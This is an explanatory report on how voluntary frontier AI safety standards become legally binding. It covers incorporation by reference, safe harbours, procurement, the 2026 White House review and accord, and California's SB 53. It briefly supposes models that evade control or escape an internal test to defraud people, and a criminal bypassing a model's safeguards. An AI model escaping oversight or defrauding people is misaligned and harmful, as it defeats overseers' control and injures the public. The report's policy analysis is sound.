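# How voluntary safety standards for frontier AI become legally binding

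## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing or managing something. Private organisations write most standards, including the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) and ASTM International in the United States and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva. Their committees draft a text, vote on it and revise it every few years. Governments and individual companies also write some. A standards committee cannot fine a firm for ignoring its standard, and the firm breaks no rule unless a law, a contract or a court attaches a consequence.

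Most safety standards for frontier AI were voluntary at first. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and US laws and bills usually define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers, standards bodies and governments have published much advice on testing and securing these models. Legislators are now deciding how much of that advice developers should have to follow, and by what legal means.

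### The documents that serve as frontier AI standards

US state legislators often cite the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. NIST divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, published the same year, covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, impact assessments and internal audits for its AI systems. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. Both documents apply to all kinds of AI, from CV-screening tools to frontier models.

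Frontier AI frameworks are developers' own documents on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It lists four measures that all nine share: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. The nine include the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies signed, and the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which signatories may use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within NIST, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. Those agreements give CAISI access to models, but they do not amount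 to a standard because nobody has published a pass mark for developers to meet.

Pipeline safety offers a useful comparison for judging how specific these documents are. In the Federal Register (2024), the US government's daily journal of rules, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration allowed operators to use a certain 1¼-inch plastic pipe under a more generous design factor, provided that its wall is at least 0.121 inches thick, which an inspector can check with a caliper in a minute.

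The general AI standards don't work like that. A court could probably tell that a company with no risk process had not followed the NIST AI RMF, but it would struggle to identify a subtler breach. An auditor can establish that a company skipped an internal audit under ISO/IEC 42001, but that is little evidence of whether its model would help someone build a weapon. Company frameworks can be more exact about dangerous capabilities, because a developer may name a capability and the safeguard it will have in place before release. A regulator could hold the developer to such a commitment. But the developer chose the commitment and can usually rewrite it, and it doesn't bind competitors.

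### What happens to a developer that ignores the standard?

The legal routes differ mainly in their answer to this question.

| Route | Consequence of ignoring the standard |
|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | The developer breaks the law, because a statute or regulation has made the document binding by citing it. |
| Presumption of conformity | The developer must prove by some other means that it meets the legal duty. |
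| Safe harbour or affirmative defence | The developer loses a protection against certain lawsuits or penalties. |
| Procurement condition | The developer loses the chance to sell to a buyer that requires the standard. |
| Mandatory disclosure | The developer breaks no rule so long as it reports truthfully what it does. |
| Standard of care in court | A judge or jury may treat the departure as evidence of negligence. |

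The last route needs no new legislation. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc points out that US courts have long admitted industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Fryc also argues that the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming de facto legal requirements, though this is more a forecast than a finding. The standard-of-care decisions behind it involve a school district and a cruise line, and no court has yet shown how much weight it would give a document as general as the NIST framework. Following a standard also does not guarantee protection in court. Fryc cites punitive damages cases in which manufacturers had met industry standards but had resisted safer designs or failed to warn of a danger they knew about.

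People disagree about which routes to use for frontier AI. Some would keep standards voluntary and reward developers that follow them with legal protection or government contracts. Others would start by making developers disclose which standards they use, so that officials and the public can see what works before anyone writes it into law. Still others would make safety standards binding now, because a serious accident may happen before the evidence comes in. Incorporation by reference is the strictest route and has the longest record, so it best shows what binding developers would involve.

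### Incorporation by reference

A US federal agency must normally publish a rule in full before enforcing it, but a statute makes an exception for outside documents. Material that is "reasonably available" to the people it affects counts as published if a rule cites it and the Director of the Federal Register approves. *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure. The agency must summarise the document, explain how people can obtain it, file a copy and identify it by title, date, edition and publisher. Once the rule takes effect, the standard has "the full force and effect of the law", as the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration wrote in the Federal Register.

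Agencies use this power heavily, partly because Congress told them to. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs them to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, where that is practical and lawful. The White House Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119 sets the detailed policy. PHMSA alone has incorporated more than 80 industry standards, and its staff sit and vote on the committees that write them.

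These rules fit the AI documents awkwardly. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the kind of consensus body Congress had in mind, but it contains little about frontier risks. A company's own framework contains more, but no consensus body developed it. The Director presumes that an agency's own publications are unsuitable for that agency to incorporate, which is an obstacle to NIST incorporating its AI RMF. NIST also has no general power to regulate AI developers, so another agency would have to cite the framework.

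An incorporation covers only one edition of a standard. "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included", according to part 51, and that sentence was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in December 2025. A reference to a standard "as amended" would instead pick up each new edition automatically. That would keep the law current but also let a private committee change it by a vote of its members. American courts have been wary of such arrangements since *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court refused to let a majority of coal producers set binding wages and hours for the rest.

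Fixing the edition partly answers the objection, since a public official has at least approved the exact text. But an incorporated standard can still override a pipeline regulation if the agency provides for it, although the regulation normally prevails when the two conflict. For petroleum gas systems, section 192.11 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes the private fire code prevail over the federal rules wherever the code applies.

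### How one edition of NFPA 59 became law

NFPA 59, the Utility LP-Gas Plant Code, is a good example of how a voluntary standard gains legal force. This fire code covers the design, construction and operation of plants that hold liquefied petroleum gas for utilities.

1. Section 192.11 creates the duty. Pipeline systems that carry only petroleum gas must meet NFPA 59 or its sister code NFPA 58, depending on the type of facility. A separate list, in section 192.7, gives the edition. For years that was the 2004 edition.
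2. NFPA issued a 2018 edition, with an effective date of 6 September 2017. The legal duty stayed where it was.
3. PHMSA proposed to adopt the 2018 edition in January 2021 and took the proposal to its advisory committees that October. It published the final rule in April 2024, and the rule took effect on 28 June.
4. By then NFPA had already replaced the 2018 edition. Its 2024 edition carries an effective date of 14 September 2023, so operators came under a legal duty to follow a text that its own authors had superseded nine months earlier.
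5. In April 2026 PHMSA adopted the 2024 edition, in PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026). The amendment changes a single entry in section 192.7. PHMSA used a direct final rule, which skips the proposal stage and takes effect unless someone files an adverse comment. It has since confirmed the effective date in a further *Pipeline Safety* notice.

The new edition becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027, although PHMSA has allowed operators to follow it early. The 2018 edition took six years and nine months to become law, and the 2024 edition will have taken over three years, even with the shortcut. Updates to standards other than NFPA 59 have also taken years. PHMSA proposed another batch in August 2022 and published the final rule, *Pipeline Safety Periodic Standards Update II* (2025), in August 2025. That rule covers 19 standards.

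For pipelines, the delay is mostly a nuisance. PHMSA reports that most operators buy and apply the new editions anyway, and the main problem is confusion over having two versions in use. The delay would matter more for AI developers. An AI safety standard that became binding on 1 January 2027 after the same wait as the 2018 edition would have been finished in early 2020, before OpenAI published GPT-3. On the faster timetable, it would have been finished in September 2023.

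Pipeline-style rulemaking could not have kept up with the events of spring 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. By June, according to CSIS, the White House had considered requiring a review before release and had settled on a voluntary one.

A regulator could incorporate only general requirements, such as a duty to assess risks before release, because these go out of date slowly. But they are harder for inspectors to enforce than precise thresholds, which would need updating far more often than the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) manages. This trade-off seems to be the main practical difficulty with incorporating frontier AI standards into regulation, and faster rulemaking would reduce it but not eliminate it.

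### Who may read the law

Standards bodies fund much of their work by selling copies of their standards. Once a standard becomes law, people who must obey it may have to pay to read it. Petitioners asked the US government to stop incorporating any standard that was not free online. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) rejected the request because the office held that it lacked the authority and that the change might force regulators to write their own standards, contrary to the 1995 Act. One commenter replied, in effect, that paywalled standards are "secret law".

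Congress has gone further for pipelines. A 2011 Act forbids the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) to incorporate a document into its rules unless the public can see it for free. But the American Society of Mechanical Engineers would not agree to put its standards online permanently, because it relies on the income from them, so readers have to email PHMSA for temporary access.

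Courts have been moving towards open access. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), a federal appeals court held that a non-profit group could post standards incorporated into law free of charge, as fair use. According to the Copyright Office's summary of *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), another appeals court extended that reasoning to a for-profit website, which had posted ten ASTM standards that form part of a 2018 building code. The judges thought the website was likely to win, but they were ruling only on a preliminary injunction and left open how much the copying would hurt ASTM's sales. ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, so most of the free copies were old editions. Publishers may therefore lose less income when the law is slow to adopt new editions.

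The EU has reached a similar result in a different way. Its Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016) that harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards and ordered the release of several on toy safety. In April 2026, it dealt with ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions, which a tobacco directive cites. Baldari (2026) reports that people must be able to consult those methods freely and without discrimination. The case notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) links this requirement to the rule of law.

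The standards bodies still contest the release of their standards. CEN and CENELEC (2026), which write European standards, stress that the court has never ruled on whether copyright exists in these texts. ISO and its sister body IEC have sued the Commission over the release of their documents, arguing that international standards need to be assessed separately from harmonised ones (*Case T-631/24*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001, so a law that made it compulsory would raise the same dispute. The NIST AI RMF and the companies' published frameworks are already free to read, so making them compulsory would not raise it.

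### Colorado, and the frontier laws so far

Colorado came closest to writing a named AI standard into law. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan, rather than frontier models as such. It required deployers, the businesses that use these systems, to run a risk management programme in line with the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. Developers and deployers that followed one of these frameworks also gained an affirmative defence against actions by the state's attorney general, meaning they could defeat a claim by proving certain facts.

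This arrangement was looser than the one for NFPA 59, under which a pipeline operator must meet one edition of one code. A Colorado deployer could choose among frameworks, and somebody would have had to decide whether an unlisted one counted as "recognised". The arrangement did not last in that form. Fryc reports that the state's AI Policy Working Group removed the references to external standards in its proposed revision. That proposal came before the replacement law of 2026 and does not by itself settle what the enacted text requires, but it shows that the people reworking the Act had lost enthusiasm for named standards.

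No frontier AI law or bill in Fryc's survey incorporates a named technical standard. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose to what extent they use national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Two Illinois bills, SB 3312 and HB 4799, would go further by requiring developers to build such standards into their safety frameworks, but they don't name any either. If either bill passed, a developer accused of ignoring industry consensus could argue that no consensus existed, and a court would have to decide which documents the legislature meant.

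## Keeping standards voluntary and rewarding developers that follow them

The Illinois bills would require developers to follow an industry consensus that has barely formed. Supporters of voluntary standards would rather let that consensus form first. In the meantime, they would reward developers that adopt good practices, mainly by protecting them from lawsuits or awarding them government contracts.

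### The case for waiting

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest argument for this approach. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has also worked in the Trump administration, points out that researchers can't fully explain how frontier models work or reliably control them. He expects them to solve these problems piecemeal, so a law that prescribed today's methods might soon require developers to use outdated ones.

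Legislators have already had this problem with the computing thresholds that define frontier models. Ball points out that many of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Developers also update their models almost weekly, far faster than the pipeline regulator can adopt a new fire code.

Some supporters also distrust the officials who would run a mandatory system. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power". It would have developers share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called a recent proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft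 leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. Sacks presumably worries that the biggest companies would shape rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

As Amodei's proposal suggests, some developers want to be regulated. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds urgent calls for regulation but no clear rules. This could strengthen the case for voluntary standards, because if the companies that build the models can't yet write the rules, a legislature would probably struggle to write them too.

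### Executive Order 14409 and the summer's model releases

The main federal measure of this kind is an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

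Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public a week later, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable and the more powerful Mythos, and Anthropic suspended access to both. The government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable on 30 June, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. The law firm Steptoe reports that Anthropic agreed in return to coordinate future launches with the government.

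The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to hold back a model before launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 approved organisations on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

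The official was right about the order, which could not have created a permit system without authority from Congress, as Just Security points out, and did not invoke any. But another clause of the order preserves the powers that agencies already hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against Anthropic. The government only made a request to OpenAI, but it had just forced a competitor's product off the market.

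*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the programme is voluntary "in name only". The think tank has little trust in the president, but Ball reached much the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Ball added that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to get approval.

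The administration finalised its review framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. The framework reportedly exempts US companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). OpenAI put its next model, Astra, through the review before releasing it in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "productive process" (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

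No general rule makes developers wait for approval, but OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 for 13 days at the government's request. A developer that refused such a request would have to guess how officials might respond. This is a problem for people who favour voluntary standards as a way to keep politics out of model releases. A binding law can restrict developers, but it can also protect them from arbitrary decisions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on Fable's return reported that Anthropic itself asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

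### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to set up and monitor internal controls on their models, hire an independent auditor to check those controls and have a board committee review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

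The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets it out:

| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team to track the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
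| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members review its compliance |

The accord sets no penalty for missing a date, and the timetable has no deadline for the auditors to finish. The bigger weakness is that the minimum standards are internal to each company, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own controls but would have no common standard for judging whether they are good enough.

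### Who has to prove what in court

Voluntary standards can also serve as evidence in lawsuits. In a negligence case, the injured party must prove that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Fryc cites *Elledge* (2000), a school district case in which a child was hurt on a playground in South Carolina. The appeals court held that the jury should have heard about national playground safety guidelines.

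Following the industry's usual practice does not always protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though few tugs carried them. An AI developer could likewise be held liable even if its safeguards match those of its competitors.

An affirmative defence makes the outcome more predictable. The claimant still has to prove its case, but the defendant can then win by proving, for example, that it followed a named standard. A full safe harbour blocks the claim altogether for developers that qualify.

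Ball proposes a safe harbour of this kind. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongful injury, for harm that users caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped from an internal test and defrauded people.

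Suppose a criminal bypasses a model's safeguards and uses it to attack a Texas water utility, destroying pumps worth $20 million. The utility sues the developer for negligence. The developer had followed the NIST AI RMF, but its testers had warned of a similar weakness before release.

With no statute, the utility has to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the damage, and either side could win. The developer will show the jury its NIST paperwork and argue that the criminal is to blame. The utility will show the jury the testers' warning.

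The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) would not affect this lawsuit. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so its affirmative defence does not apply to the utility's claim. If the attorney general sued, the state would first have to prove a breach, for example that the developer built the model intending to encourage crime. The developer could then avoid liability by proving that it had discovered the breach through an internal review and had substantially complied with NIST's framework or a recognised equivalent.

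Under Ball's full safe harbour, a certified developer would ask the court to dismiss the utility's claim at the outset. The utility could continue only if it had evidence of recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. The testers' warning might be enough, depending on how serious it was and what the developer did about it. Without such evidence, the utility or its insurer would bear the $20 million loss, unless the criminal could pay.

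Ball also suggests a milder version, in which certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. The utility could still win by proving ordinary negligence. Lawmakers could apply this rule to all claims or limit it to the largest losses, such as property damage above $500 million.

### Why protect developers at all?

Ball's main reason is that AI is becoming a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company over a fraudster's calls. Ball also thinks litigation is a poor way to set safety rules. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Claimants would go after the richest company in the supply chain instead of the most culpable one. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in US tort cases reaches victims.

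The comparison with telephones is the weakest part of this argument. A phone company doesn't design what callers say, but a developer trains its model to answer some requests and refuse others. Ball's list of safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick, and Ball writes that only the developer could take primary responsibility for such tasks. That seems a good reason to keep some liability for developers that do them badly. The case against leaving standards to juries is stronger, especially while experts disagree about what reasonable care requires.

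State legislators have considered giving legal protection to developers that comply with standards, but they have been slow to enact protection from private lawsuits. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was close to Ball's plan. Under the original bill, private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and certification would have been a defence to claims for injury or property damage. The bill had not become law by the end of that year.

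Illinois (SB 3502 and SB 3590), Maryland (HB 712) and Vermont (H 792) were considering safe harbours from product liability claims when Fryc surveyed them in March 2026. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the attorney general information about its training data, the risks it foresaw and the results of its adversarial testing. Companies that deploy AI but don't develop it would need only a risk management framework that draws on external standards.

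Unlike TRAIGA, these bills would cover private lawsuits. But they do not define "best practices", so a developer might not learn whether it qualified until a court ruled, which would remove much of the certainty that a safe harbour should provide. A New York bill on automated decisions, S 1169, avoids this problem by naming the NIST AI RMF and letting the state's attorney general designate alternatives.

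### Government contracts as a lever

The best precedent for rewarding voluntary compliance is the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, whose history Liu (2026) traces in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*. NIST published the framework as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2016 federal officials reorganised the annual security audits of government agencies around its five functions, so agencies began working with it before anyone required them to. An executive order then made it mandatory for federal agencies in 2017. They had 90 days to report on how they were implementing it, and those that did badly risked cuts to their IT budgets.

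The framework spread to private companies through government contracts. Ohio, Utah, Connecticut and Iowa later wrote it into safe harbour laws, which give a company an affirmative defence against data breach lawsuits if its security programme follows a recognised standard. The framework is still voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure.

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights started in a similar way and failed. The Obama administration published it in 2012 as a set of voluntary principles and planned to turn them into law. Companies thought the administration's 2015 draft bill would stifle innovation, privacy groups found it full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu argues that the government could impose the Cybersecurity Framework on its own agencies and suppliers, but needed Congress to act before it could impose privacy rules on companies like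 Facebook.

Frontier AI developers sell to the government, so Liu thinks officials could repeat the cybersecurity approach. In September 2026, Liu presented this as an opportunity and did not identify any contract rule that already required frontier safety practices. Federal buyers do set other conditions. Under a July 2025 order, for example, agencies may buy only language models that meet the order's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

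Procurement can also work against a cautious developer, because a contract condition promotes safety only if the buyer wants safety more than unrestricted use. After a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, the Defense Department tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". It reaffirmed its ban on Mythos in September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

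### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The voluntary approach depends heavily on whether companies keep their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined 16 companies that had signed up to eight commitments first announced by the Biden administration in 2023. They used a detailed rubric to score each company on public evidence that it had met each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

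These figures probably understate what the companies did, because a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. The study is better evidence that outsiders can't verify the promises than evidence that companies broke them.

The record since then is mixed. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let the government test their models before release. But xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and didn't publish one until that August.

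Anthropic's experience is more worrying for supporters of voluntary standards, because the company took its commitments unusually seriously. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause training of more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that stopping while less careful competitors continued would not make the world safer, and it promised regular public risk reports instead. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to any promise that puts a developer at a disadvantage because its competitors haven't made it. Voluntary standards are therefore likely to be weakest where following them would make a developer lose its lead.

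### The danger of rewarding a weak standard

Legal protection could give developers more reason to make demanding safety commitments. Critics object that a safe harbour tied to a weak standard would remove liability without making anyone safer. Under the NIST AI RMF, for example, a developer could set its own risk tolerance high, follow the framework faithfully and still release a dangerous model. If compliance also shielded it from lawsuits, the developer would have less reason to take further precautions.

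Ball anticipates the objection that developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the government could revoke the licence of any negligent certifier. Every developer it had certified would then lose protection, including those that had caused no harm, so careful companies would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. The exclusion for gross negligence would still cover the worst conduct.

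A government probably would not carry out this threat. If one certifier covered several of the largest developers, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and officials might well look for a reason not to revoke it. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct. It also does little about an honest, diligent certifier with a poor standard, which may be the more likely problem while the science is immature.

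A rebuttable presumption would be safer, because a claimant could still persuade a court that the standard was inadequate. Ball concedes that this weaker protection might lead some developers not to join.

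## Requiring developers to disclose which standards they use

A safe harbour works only if someone can identify a standard good enough to justify legal protection for developers who follow it. Supporters of mandatory disclosure doubt that anyone can do this yet for frontier AI, so they would start by requiring developers to publish their safety practices. California has taken this approach since 1 January 2026 under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027.

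### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added new sections to the state's Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757.10. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

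Each large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer whose published framework did not cover standards would break the law.

The clause does not require developers to adopt any particular standard. A company could probably satisfy it by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and found it of little use for frontier risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates the duty in saying that frameworks "must show alignment" with national and international standards. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill is more accurate in saying that it "does not prescribe any particular standards".

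The framework has legal force because the developer must "comply with" it. A developer that breaks a promise in its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide by the AI evaluation group METR for laboratory staff, therefore describes these commitments as legally binding (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A developer that promised in its framework to keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would make that voluntary standard binding on itself. It could later withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

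SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule covers blog posts and interviews as well as the framework.

### Federal guidance as a substitute for state reporting

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to these rules. The alternative must set reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

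Suppose CAISI published voluntary guidance asking developers to report serious incidents to it within ten days, and California designated the guidance. A developer could declare that it would follow the guidance instead of the state's rules. As long as it followed the guidance, California would treat it as compliant, even though it sent its reports to CAISI rather than to the state. If it reported an incident on day twelve, it would violate SB 53, even though the guidance was voluntary when CAISI wrote it.

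This combines incorporation by reference with presumption of conformity, and each developer chooses whether to opt in. It applies only to incident reporting, so a developer could not use federal guidance to avoid publishing a framework. The state must also withdraw the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions, so someone has to track its revisions.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic have responded

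OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework commits OpenAI to very little on general AI standards. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" standards that include ISO 42001 and the NIST AI RMF, which would be true even if it had read both documents and rejected most of their recommendations.

OpenAI is more definite about security. It says it validates its security controls through measures including ISO 27001 certification, which covers information security management, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor tests how well controls work over several months.

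Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework includes a tiered system for evaluating models' capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and sabotage. Anthropic also holds an ISO 42001 certificate from an accredited auditor, Schellman, whereas OpenAI does not claim one in its framework. Anthropic announced its certificate before SB 53 existed, and losing it would break the law only if Anthropic had promised in its framework to keep it.

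| What the developer has said | What would probably count as a breach |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: ISO 42001 and the NIST AI RMF inform its approach | Almost nothing, unless OpenAI had never considered them |
| OpenAI: ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits help validate its security controls | Losing the certification or stopping the audits without changing the framework |
| OpenAI: it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Releasing a model that its own assessment had placed above those levels |
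| Anthropic: it evaluates models under a tiered system | Skipping an evaluation that the framework requires |
| Anthropic: it holds an ISO 42001 certificate | Claiming, as evidence of how it manages catastrophic risk, a certificate it no longer held |

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a second safety document alongside the one they wrote for regulators. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy", which may go beyond the law. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that exceed legal requirements. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause from the voluntary document, so SB 53's rules on changing a framework apparently did not apply. Companies therefore have an incentive to put their most demanding promises in the voluntary document, where breaking one does not by itself lead to a fine.

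### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as "quite similar" to SB 53, except that developers must publish more detailed frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Its clause on standards resembles California's. *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, so a first offence would cost a developer no more than in California.

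Illinois legislators considered requiring developers to build industry standards into their frameworks, but the frontier law they enacted in July 2026, SB 315, follows California in relying on published frameworks. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the law also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state.

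SB 53 would have required independent audits in California starting in 2030, but its supporters dropped them to reduce opposition, according to a later California Assembly analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. California has since enacted SB 813, but without the strong legal protection in the original bill. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that developers may choose to be audited by a state-designated body, and that a court may consider the audit when deciding liability but not treat it as conclusive.

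The Illinois audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. But if the auditors check each developer only against its own promises, the audits will have the same weakness as those under the White House accord.

### The case for disclosure first

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts to advise on an alternative. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 drew on it. The fullest account of the reasoning is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Singer, Bateman and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

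Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for legislators, who may write ineffective safety practices into law if they act too early but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. Their proposal would reduce this dilemma by producing evidence faster. Developers would design their own safeguards, because they have most of the technical expertise, but would disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies would check their claims.

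Disclosure lets officials learn how developers' methods compare before they require one. OpenAI's framework, for example, shows that the company has barely begun to work out how to assess whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, so a law that required a particular test before release might force every developer to use a poor method. OpenAI has an interest in avoiding tests, but disclosure would at least let officials see its reasoning.

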